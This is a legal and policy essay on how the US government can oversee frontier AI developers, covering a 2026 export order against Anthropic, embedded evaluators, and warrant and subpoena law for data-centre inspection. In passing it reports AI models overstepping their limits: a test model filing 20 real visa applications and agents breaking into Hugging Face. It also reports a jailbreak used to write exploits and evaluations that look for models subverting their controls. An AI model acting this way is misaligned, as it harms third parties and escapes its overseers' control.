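On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national access to them. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a briefing by the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days earlier the President had signed the executive order that disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

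Researchers at Amazon had prompted the letter by finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to identify software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the export control bureau, sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a wider rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

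The letter rested on two provisions. One is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but found no precedent for turning a rule about named countries into a requirement for every foreign person. The requirement covered even people with no obvious link to those countries' military intelligence, such as a Canadian engineer.

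The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a powerful AI model better, but Congress tied it to a process in which agencies identify the technology and take public comment. A confidential letter to one company skips the public comment. The government could answer that "interim" controls are meant for cases that cannot wait.

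### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only if something leaves the country or reaches a foreign national in a way the regulations cover. The regulations treat a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For users in the United States, the order therefore depended on whether typing a question to a model and reading its reply releases the model's technology.

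*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argued that it probably is not. A user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The definition of a deemed export also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source.

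That last comparison answers the government's best argument, which is distillation. Someone who sends a model enormous numbers of questions can train a rival model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But if laborious reconstruction does not turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why distillation should turn a chat session into one. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The theory may be sound for a detailed weapons design, but it does not support this order, which restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to build.

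Mayer Brown adds that the BIS website still carries three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry reads as putting remote use of cloud software outside export controls. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. Courts treat pending bills as weak evidence of what an older law means because members sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt. The advisory opinions are therefore more damaging to the Department's position than the bill.

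The Commerce Department's legal claim was strongest over Anthropic's own foreign employees who handle the weights, because a person who has the weights and knows the architecture has the whole model. Yet when Lutnick first relaxed the order, on 26 June, he exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 requirement, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign staff.

### How the lawsuit and the order ended

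Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its engineers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside as beyond the government's powers, and NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quoted its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency sanctions.

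The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Legion then voluntarily dropped its case, Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

The company will also find the order hard to challenge. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual right to court review of agency decisions and the rule in section 555(c) against unauthorized demands. A company can still argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers or violated the Constitution, but judges accept such claims less readily. It is therefore rational for a company that is quickly losing customers to negotiate, even if it thinks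 the order is unlawful.

### What Anthropic promised

The controls ended after a negotiation. Anthropic installed a new classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Spencer Fane, it also promised to:

- look for security risks on its own initiative
- work with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models
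- report malicious activity
- give the government access to frontier models before release
- share information quickly about new jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards
- set aside compute for joint research
- work toward a security standard for the whole industry.

In the letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." He set no criteria for reimposing them and no procedure for contesting that decision. The commitments bind only Anthropic, but OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved customers at the government's request.

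### Whether an export power can buy a power to inspect

Nothing on the list gives officials job logs, entry to a data centre or staff messages. If the Commerce Department had asked for them as a condition of lifting the controls, part of that request would have rested on powers it already holds. The Export Control Reform Act lets it demand books and records from companies subject to the Act and carry out inspections before granting a licence. In its 2018 settlement with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, the department went further and used its export powers to obtain something close to embedded inspectors. ZTE had admitted illegal shipments to Iran and then misled officials about how it had disciplined staff. It agreed to accept, for ten years, a team of compliance coordinators chosen by BIS and answerable to it.

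But ZTE had broken export law, and the coordinators were there to check that it did not do so again. The Commerce Department did not accuse Anthropic of any violation. The nearest constitutional rule comes from disputes over building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an agency could not demand public access across a family's beachfront land in return for a permit, because the condition did not serve the purpose for which the agency could have refused the permit. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning extends to export licences, where they tend to defer to the government on national security. If it did, a condition that Anthropic prove its safeguards worked against foreign users would pass easily, but a condition that it hand over staff messages about a domestic training run would probably fail.

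Two courts have disagreed over how much pressure the government may put on Anthropic. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from dealing with it, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late August a judge in northern California held that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the administrative record offered to justify the measures "slim." In separate litigation a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and the company has asked that court to reconsider, according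 to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case concerned inspection, but both affect how freely a company can refuse a government request, and refusing will be riskier if the panel's decision stands.

The government can therefore use an export restriction to extract promises and enforce them by threatening to restore the restriction, but this does not give it a right of inspection. If Anthropic broke its promise of pre-release access, officials could not get a court order to produce the model unless a statute authorised one. A contract would put the government in a stronger position, because a federal agency that buys a developer's services can write audit rights into the agreement and sue for breach, though such rights normally cover only work under the contract.

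### Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which judged Anthropic's new classifier "extraordinarily strong", is the federal government's main office for testing AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. It cannot compel developers to do anything and works through agreements instead. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

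CAISI's staff test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that testing with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. The testing covered frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI is describing its own partnership, but the incentive is believable, since a developer gets free expert testing and some official credibility. The tests cover only models that the developer chooses to hand over, so they reveal nothing about runs it hasn't disclosed, and little about how many chips it used or what managers knew.

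Access through CAISI is less clearly voluntary because CAISI belongs to the department that can restrict a model's export. When that department asks to test a model in 2026, the developer knows what happened in June, even if no official mentions it.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement for the whole industry in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September.

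OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors may see material including model checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

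The other two have published more about their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their controls during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides any request for further access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, though the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no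 payment from OpenAI and warns that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

Critics focused on that difference. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack chats where OpenAI staff discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must bring in the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but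 concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. His reading seems right, at least for this phase, because an employee does not lose access after six weeks or need permission to hear from a colleague.

For a government, the more important limit is that the evaluators report to the public and the company's board, so an agency learns from them roughly what the public learns. But an agency with compulsory process could later demand any unredacted report in the board's files.

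### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

OpenAI also presented its pilot as a step toward its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September. The six signatories undertook to build internal controls that track what their models can do, create teams to run the controls, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee those teams. Trump called the accord "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor and should announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards in place, and a committee of its board will "aim" to have met to review compliance.

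None of this lets a federal official see anything. The company hires the auditor, and its board reviews the results. The accord could still acquire legal weight indirectly, because a company that publicly announces internal controls and then ignores them gives the FTC the broken promise it needs for a deception case. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to make the framework binding.

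The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for turning these promises into policy. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. The deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with the force's creation, as MeriTalk (2026) suggests, or 12 February if it began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Stan (2026) counts it in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan also cites a White House account that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

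The task force has used firmer language than its powers support. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test, unable to load a practice version of a government form, had found the real one on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, then took charge of designing a reporting process, and a day later three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Clayton has since spoken of "requiring" laboratories to address harms, and MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering mandatory reports. A task force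 cannot impose such a duty, but the President could try to do so under section 705 or ask Congress to.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The obvious model is FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can examine brokers' books and fine them because federal securities law requires most brokers to join. Without a similar law, an AI body could bind only the developers that joined, and only for as long as they stayed.

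### The case for and against relying on agreement

Speed is the best argument for voluntary access. Within 18 days of the June order, Anthropic had built a new safeguard, a federal laboratory had tested it, and the two sides had agreed on terms. A contested subpoena can wait longer than that for a hearing. Cooperation also brings in people who know what to look for. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on tests for deceptive behaviour, and few agencies could assemble such a team from their own staff. Voluntary access also avoids litigation over the meaning of a 1950 statute. Companies may also volunteer information that no inspector would have thought to request, as Anthropic did when it reported the visa applications.

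When access is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders see, and its choices matter most when something has gone wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites the voluntary investigations after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Voluntary access also selects the wrong companies, because a developer with nothing to hide will admit evaluators to help its reputation, while one that has concealed a large training run has every reason to claim confidentiality. A company can withdraw with little consequence unless officials are ready to punish it, in which case the arrangement is no longer really voluntary.

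Access obtained under pressure has its own problems. The June bargain had no published criteria, gave customers such as Legion no hearing, and left other developers unsure what standards applied. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards and legal authorities it relied on when it restricted models, and how a company could seek reconsideration. A statute would have answered those questions in advance. The 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, which was meant to make the process more orderly, passed without a public result.

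Access by agreement seems adequate for testing models, because a developer benefits from the results and can hand over a copy of the model without exposing much else, but it is a poor way to find out whether a developer has hidden something.

### Consent in the running example

If the developer in the example owns the data centre and agrees to all three requests, it can export the logs within a day, walk inspectors through the halls and search its own chat and agent records for the name of the run. It can also lend the agency an engineer to explain what a cryptic job name means, which may be more useful than the log itself. A regulator that has been guessing at the size of a run from power bills would learn a great deal from this access.

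A developer that rents its machines can hand over its own scheduler's logs, but it needs the cloud provider's agreement to bring anyone into the data center. Whether the developer may share what staff wrote on company systems depends partly on what the staff have agreed to, and it cannot open their private accounts. It can share messages between AI agents more easily, as long as the agents ran on its own machines.

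A developer that has chosen not to declare a run will probably offer only limited access. Its lawyers might propose a briefing instead of the logs, logs for one cluster but not another, or a visit in three weeks, when the run could be over. The agency could not punish the developer for any of these offers. A refusal would not by itself give the agency grounds for a search either, since courts do not treat exercising a right to refuse as evidence of wrongdoing.

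Before the developer replies, the agency should ask it in writing to preserve the logs and messages. The request does not oblige the developer to hand anything over. But anyone who destroys records to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction commits a serious crime, and a dated letter makes it much harder to claim later that the deletion was routine.

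## Demanding records and entering premises

If a developer refuses a voluntary request, the agency has to use compulsory process, and the Fourth Amendment limits what it can demand. The amendment covers "papers" as well as "houses", and the Supreme Court has long applied it to business records and commercial buildings. An agency can usually demand documents without asking a judge first, but it can seldom enter a locked building without a judge's approval. In both cases, a statute must already authorize the demand, as section 705 of the Defense Production Act might.

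### A single demand for records

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a federal wage administrator subpoenaed newspaper publishers to find out whether the wage law covered them and whether they were breaking it. The publishers argued that he had to prove the law covered them before he could see their records. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency needs no probable cause for such a subpoena if Congress has authorized the inquiry and the documents are relevant to it. A subpoena is a mild form of search because no officer enters the building and the company can object before a judge.

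Courts still quote the Supreme Court's test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), under which an agency's demand is valid if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information. A court had ordered salt producers to report on their compliance with a Federal Trade Commission order, and the companies refused the Commission's later demand for more detailed reports. Justice Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate on mere suspicion or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

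In the example, a subpoena for the job logs of one data centre over four months would easily pass the test. The agency would not have to show that the run exceeded any legal threshold, just as the wage administrator did not have to show that his law covered the publishers. A demand for every log from every cluster the developer has used would be easier to challenge, though judges often narrow an excessive subpoena instead of rejecting it. Under the same test, a request for what twelve named employees wrote about one run would be much harder to challenge than a request for "all communications about safety".

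This lenient standard depends on pre-compliance review, the chance to have a neutral decision-maker examine the demand before the company faces punishment for refusing. No review is needed unless the company objects, in which case it can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Labor Department to subpoena a North Dakota motel's payroll and sales records without a warrant because the motel could contest the subpoena in court before suffering any penalty.

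### Reports with no end date

A standing duty to report is harder to defend than a subpoena, because the government does not have to justify each demand. The leading case in the government's favour is the Supreme Court's *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974). Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union had challenged the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep customer records and report some transactions to the government. The Court upheld the Act's record-keeping duties and its requirements to report foreign and domestic transactions.

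The Supreme Court upheld the domestic reporting requirements largely because the Treasury had asked for so little. The statute let the Treasury demand reports on almost any payment, and the lower court struck down the domestic provisions for that reason. The Supreme Court looked instead at the regulations, which covered only cash transactions above $10,000 and exempted established customers whose cash dealings were normal for their business. Banks had to keep many more records than they reported, including copies of most checks above $100, but officials could see those only through existing legal process. Justices Powell and Blackmun joined the six-justice majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

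In 2018, New York City passed a broader ordinance that required home-sharing platforms to send a city enforcement office a monthly report on every short-term rental, with the host's name, address, phone number, email, rent received and payment account. Judge Engelmayer (2019), in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, blocked it before it took effect. He found that the Fourth Amendment applied even though no official would enter an office, and that the platforms had their own privacy interest in records about their users. The second finding would help a cloud provider trying to protect its customers' records, because the third-party doctrine weakens the customers' claims rather than the provider's.

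The judge credited the city with listing the data precisely, which left officials no room to single out particular companies, but he called the scale "breathtaking". In 2016 the law would have covered more than 700,000 bookings on Airbnb alone, and the city at one point read the penalty clause to allow more than $1 billion in fines against the company. The law had no end date, applied whether or not anyone suspected a listing of a violation, and gave the platforms no neutral forum in which to object. The city also struggled to show that it needed so much data, since it had previously sent the two platforms only 15 targeted subpoenas in total. The ruling was preliminary. Airbnb settled in 2020, and the city replaced the monthly demand with a narrower quarterly one.

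In April 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court reached the opposite result. She rejected a challenge by the ride company Wheely to New York's requirement that car services report the time, driver and location of each trip, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). The location data is precise to about three feet, according to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026). By the company's account, McMahon held that car services are a closely regulated industry, that the rules are reasonable for such an industry, and that the companies could obtain pre-compliance review by suing in state court.

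Wheely appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) attacked the last holding in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. It argues that a judge reviewing a subpoena can ask whether that particular demand on that company goes too far, but a rule requiring all the data every month leaves the judge nothing to adjust. It also argues that the court's reasoning is circular, because the company's right to sue would become the reason it loses. The first argument is persuasive as long as the judge can only uphold or strike down the rule, but it would be much weaker if a statute let the judge shorten, narrow or suspend one company's reports.

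A quarterly notice of the largest training runs, like the one the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would be close to the banks' cash reports because it has a high threshold, concerns the developer's own conduct, and would reach few companies. A monthly copy of everything in the scheduling software would look more like the rental reports, and more so if it came from a cloud provider, whose database also covers customers under no suspicion. The bank case suggests that a statute can sensibly require developers to keep full logs for years, report only the largest runs, and release the rest when an agency serves a subpoena.

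The law on continuous measurement is less settled. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a rule requiring electronic devices in trucks to record driving hours, treating trucking as a closely regulated industry. In 2023 the appeals court in New Orleans set aside a rule requiring GPS trackers on charter fishing boats, mainly because Congress had not authorized it, and expressed serious Fourth Amendment concerns. In April 2026 the Cato Institute filed a brief in *Thompson v. Wilson* asking the Supreme Court to review Maine's requirement that lobstermen carry trackers around the clock. One question in the petition is whether courts must weigh the physical trespass on the owner's property as well as the loss of privacy. Under a trespass test, a government sensor bolted to a developer's racks could be harder to justify than a feed of equivalent figures from the developer's own meters.

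### Why entry usually needs a warrant

Two Supreme Court decisions from 1967 set the basic rule for regulatory inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, a businessman refused to unlock his warehouse for a fire inspector who had no warrant. The Court ruled that neither man could be punished for insisting on one. Without a warrant, an occupant can find out whether the law covers an inspection, and how far it may go, only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

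But the Court made these warrants easier to get than criminal ones. An inspector does not have to suspect a violation at the particular address. A judge can issue an administrative warrant if the building meets reasonable standards for choosing places to inspect, such as its age or the time since the last visit. The warrant still shows the owner that the inspector has legal authority and sets the limits of the search.

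Eleven years later, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court applied the rule to inspections under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which authorized workplace inspections but did not mention warrants. It held that the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business was right to turn away an inspector who had no warrant. Inspectors could get a warrant either with specific evidence of an existing violation or by showing that a general enforcement plan had selected the business by neutral criteria. The government objected that requiring warrants would eliminate surprise. The Court answered that most businesses consent, and that after a refusal inspectors can get a warrant *ex parte*, without telling the company, and return unannounced.

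### The closely regulated exception

The main exception covers closely regulated industries, which the government supervises so heavily that owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. The Supreme Court applied it to liquor sellers in 1970 and to gun dealers in 1972. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) added mining. Congress had required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and set detailed safety standards, so operators knew what to expect. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a federal court for an injunction rather than force its way in.

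In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law aimed at car theft and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set out a three-part test for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business:

1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that scheme.
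3. The inspection program must be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. Owners must know that inspections will happen and what they cover, and the law must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Justice Sotomayor's 5–4 majority opinion in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused faced immediate arrest and up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the duty to show the register because operators had no chance to have a demand reviewed before complying. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep a register. Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify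 because nothing inherent in running one posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare."

Sotomayor added that the law would have failed even if the business had been closely regulated. The city did not need on-demand searches, because an officer could obtain a warrant without notifying the business, or guard the register until a hearing if he suspected tampering. The law also set no limit on how often the police could inspect. In his SCOTUSblog analysis, *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little wrote that the decision appeared to narrow the older doctrine.

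Lower courts have extended the exception far beyond the Supreme Court's four industries. Justice Scalia's dissent in *Patel* listed pharmacies, nursing homes, fishing operations and rabbit dealers as examples. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* criticizes the expansion on behalf of business owners. The Tenth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court based in Denver, was more cautious in a case about a Kansas kennel, sending it back to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and the potential threat to the public.

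### Whether frontier AI could qualify

The government's best argument comes from *Dewey*. The mine operator said that his trade lacked a long history of regulation, and the Court replied that a test based only on an industry's age would produce absurd results, because new industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections. That reply fits frontier AI well. The danger has also been easier to demonstrate since the Hugging Face break-in. Frontier developers are few and sophisticated, and their lawyers would know exactly what a federal inspection law required. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015) noted that the dissenters in *Patel* doubted that the four recognized industries pose unique risks. If junkyards qualify for warrantless inspection because thieves sell them stolen parts, a company whose models can attack computer networks seems a stronger candidate.

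The developer's best argument against being treated as a closely regulated industry is that almost no regulation specific to frontier AI exists yet. A few recent state laws cover frontier developers, but no general federal statute does. Developers also follow rules on wages, tax and consumer protection, but the Court in *Barlow's* refused to count rules that apply to all employers. A developer could add that its data centre is not dangerous in the way that a mine is. Inspectors would mostly want to read logs, which makes the search more like the one in *Patel*, and an owner does not lose privacy in its papers merely because its product is risky.

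Under current law, the developer should win this argument. Even if a court accepted the danger, it would still look for a regulatory scheme that had given the company notice of inspections, and it would find almost nothing.

Congress could change that with a comprehensive statute. If it required licences, safety standards, retained logs and inspections at fixed intervals, a developer that went on training large models would know what it had accepted. The mining statute was only a few years old when the Court decided *Dewey*, although earlier federal mine laws preceded it. Judge McMahon's ruling also suggests that a trial court may accept a dense set of licensing rules after a decade. But a sentence calling frontier AI "closely regulated" would not bind a court on a constitutional question, and an inspection power cannot supply its own justification. Los Angeles did not argue that its ordinance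 had made hotels closely regulated, and Sotomayor remarked that this was wise.

Even then, closely regulated status would not necessarily excuse Congress from providing pre-compliance review. The Liberty Justice Center's brief in *Thompson v. Wilson*, the lobster case, argues that closely regulated businesses keep the right to that review. That goes further than *Burger*, but a statute that offered review anyway would survive whichever side won. The government could also avoid the question by getting a warrant, which takes only an affidavit and perhaps a day.

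### Nuclear plants, workplaces and chemical plants

Three federal inspection systems serve here as templates for how statutes handle entry, not as sources of power over AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the nuclear and chemical weapons statutes among the less promising authorities for overseeing AI, and concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require reports and records and provide for inspections of licensed activities, as necessary for the Act's purposes. The Act does not mention resident inspectors, who work full time at nuclear plants. The Commission created them through its own programme and regulations. Section 50.70 of its rules requires a reactor operator to give inspectors rent-free office space and to allow resident inspectors "immediate unfettered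 access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identification and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The access rule works because commercial reactors need a licence to operate. An operator that shut out its resident inspector would put that licence at risk, so the Commission rarely needs a judge. Training a model requires no federal licence, so if Congress copied only the access rule, an inspector turned away by a developer would have to go to court, like the one in *Barlow's*.

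The workplace statute is worded more broadly but gives inspectors less leverage. Section 8(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets inspectors who show their credentials enter any workplace "without delay and at reasonable times", examine relevant conditions and equipment within reasonable limits, and question employees privately. Another section makes it a crime to give unauthorized advance notice of an inspection. Congress never rewrote section 8(a) after *Barlow's*, so its text still seems to grant more power than inspectors have. When an employer refuses entry, they stop and apply for a warrant. An AI inspection law could include the same right to private interviews, because a technician can quickly explain what a job name in a log refers to.

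The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which carries out a treaty under which international inspectors visit American chemical plants, specifies what the government must do if an owner refuses an inspection. Before any inspection, the government must ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection of a plant that has to report its chemicals, a judge issues an administrative warrant once the government's affidavit shows that the plant is subject to inspection, how inspectors selected it, and what they will search and when. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which starts when another country suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

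Unless the treaty requires it, inspections under the Act also may not extend to certain categories of information, including financial, personnel and research data. These limits suit chemical plants, where inspectors mostly want to check substances and equipment. If an AI statute copied them unchanged, the exclusion of research data could keep inspectors from seeing training logs, and the exclusion of personnel data could cover some staff messages.

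Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act's division between routine and challenge inspections to AI developers would restrict the inspecting agency more than the Constitution does. If the agency suspected an undeclared training run, its visit would resemble a challenge inspection, so it would need probable cause of a crime. Under *Barlow's*, it could use an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a regulatory violation. Congress can give companies more protection than the Fourth Amendment requires, and it did so for chemical plants because a foreign government could trigger the search.

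### The running example with a warrant

Suppose a statute lets the agency inspect data centres above a certain size. Without notifying the developer, the agency asks a magistrate judge for a warrant covering the halls that contain 100,000 chips. Its affidavit cites a former contractor's statement and electricity use consistent with one long computing job. The agency asks for three days to count the chips, photograph the network cabling, read the power meters and copy four months of scheduler logs.

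The first possible failure is the lack of a violation. *Barlow's* allows a warrant on specific evidence that someone is breaking a rule, but a run the agency did not know about breaks no rule unless a law required the developer to declare it. Without such a law, the agency would need the other route, a neutral inspection plan. It could show, for example, that it inspects every site above 50,000 chips once a year in an order drawn by lot, and that this site's turn has come. A plan that the agency wrote after it became suspicious would look like a pretext.

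The search could also be challenged on scope. A warrant for the data halls does not cover a chat server on the developer's network, so inspectors who copied staff messages while collecting logs would exceed it. The agency could seek the messages separately with a subpoena limited to named employees and dates. The Fourth Amendment might allow such a subpoena, though communications statutes could still forbid part of it.

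The developer could also challenge the purpose of the search. Administrative warrants are for enforcing regulations, and in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about a house fire, a plurality of the justices said that officials whose main aim is to gather evidence of a crime need a criminal warrant. If prosecutors had requested the inspection in order to charge an executive with making false statements, a court could exclude the evidence from the trial. An agency with an ordinary regulatory purpose may still report a crime it comes across.

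If the agency avoids these mistakes, it should be able to enter within days, well before a five-week run ends. The developer could refuse to honour the warrant and challenge it in a contempt hearing, as some employers have done with workplace warrants, but it would risk fines if it lost. A court would probably uphold the physical search, because chips, cables and meters are what an inspection statute would be meant to cover.

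### The running example without a warrant

Suppose inspectors arrive with only their credentials and a statute that lets them enter "at any time". The developer refuses to let them in, the agency threatens a large daily fine, and the developer asks a court for an injunction.

The government would have to show that frontier AI is closely regulated, and under current law it would probably fail. If it succeeded, it would argue that surprise is essential, because an operator can stop a job in seconds and delete its logs in minutes. That argument is stronger than the one Los Angeles made for inspecting hotel records, but the answer is much the same, since the agency could obtain a warrant without notifying the developer and still arrive unannounced. The power to enter at any time also fails the third part of the *Burger* test, because it gives the developer no way to know how often inspectors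 will come or what they may examine.

An emergency could change the outcome. If the contractor told the agency that engineers were deleting the logs, officials might lawfully prevent further deletion while a colleague sought a warrant. Logs are harder to guard than a hotel register because an administrator can erase them from another city, so officials would probably have to order the company to suspend deletion and make a sealed copy. The emergency would justify preserving the logs, but not reading them or inspecting the building.

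The agency would have much less trouble if it demanded only the logs. An administrative subpoena needs no warrant, so officials could serve it at the front desk and leave. If the developer objected, a judge would consider whether the demand was relevant and how burdensome it was, and would have little reason to ask whether the industry was closely regulated.

### Drafting errors that recur

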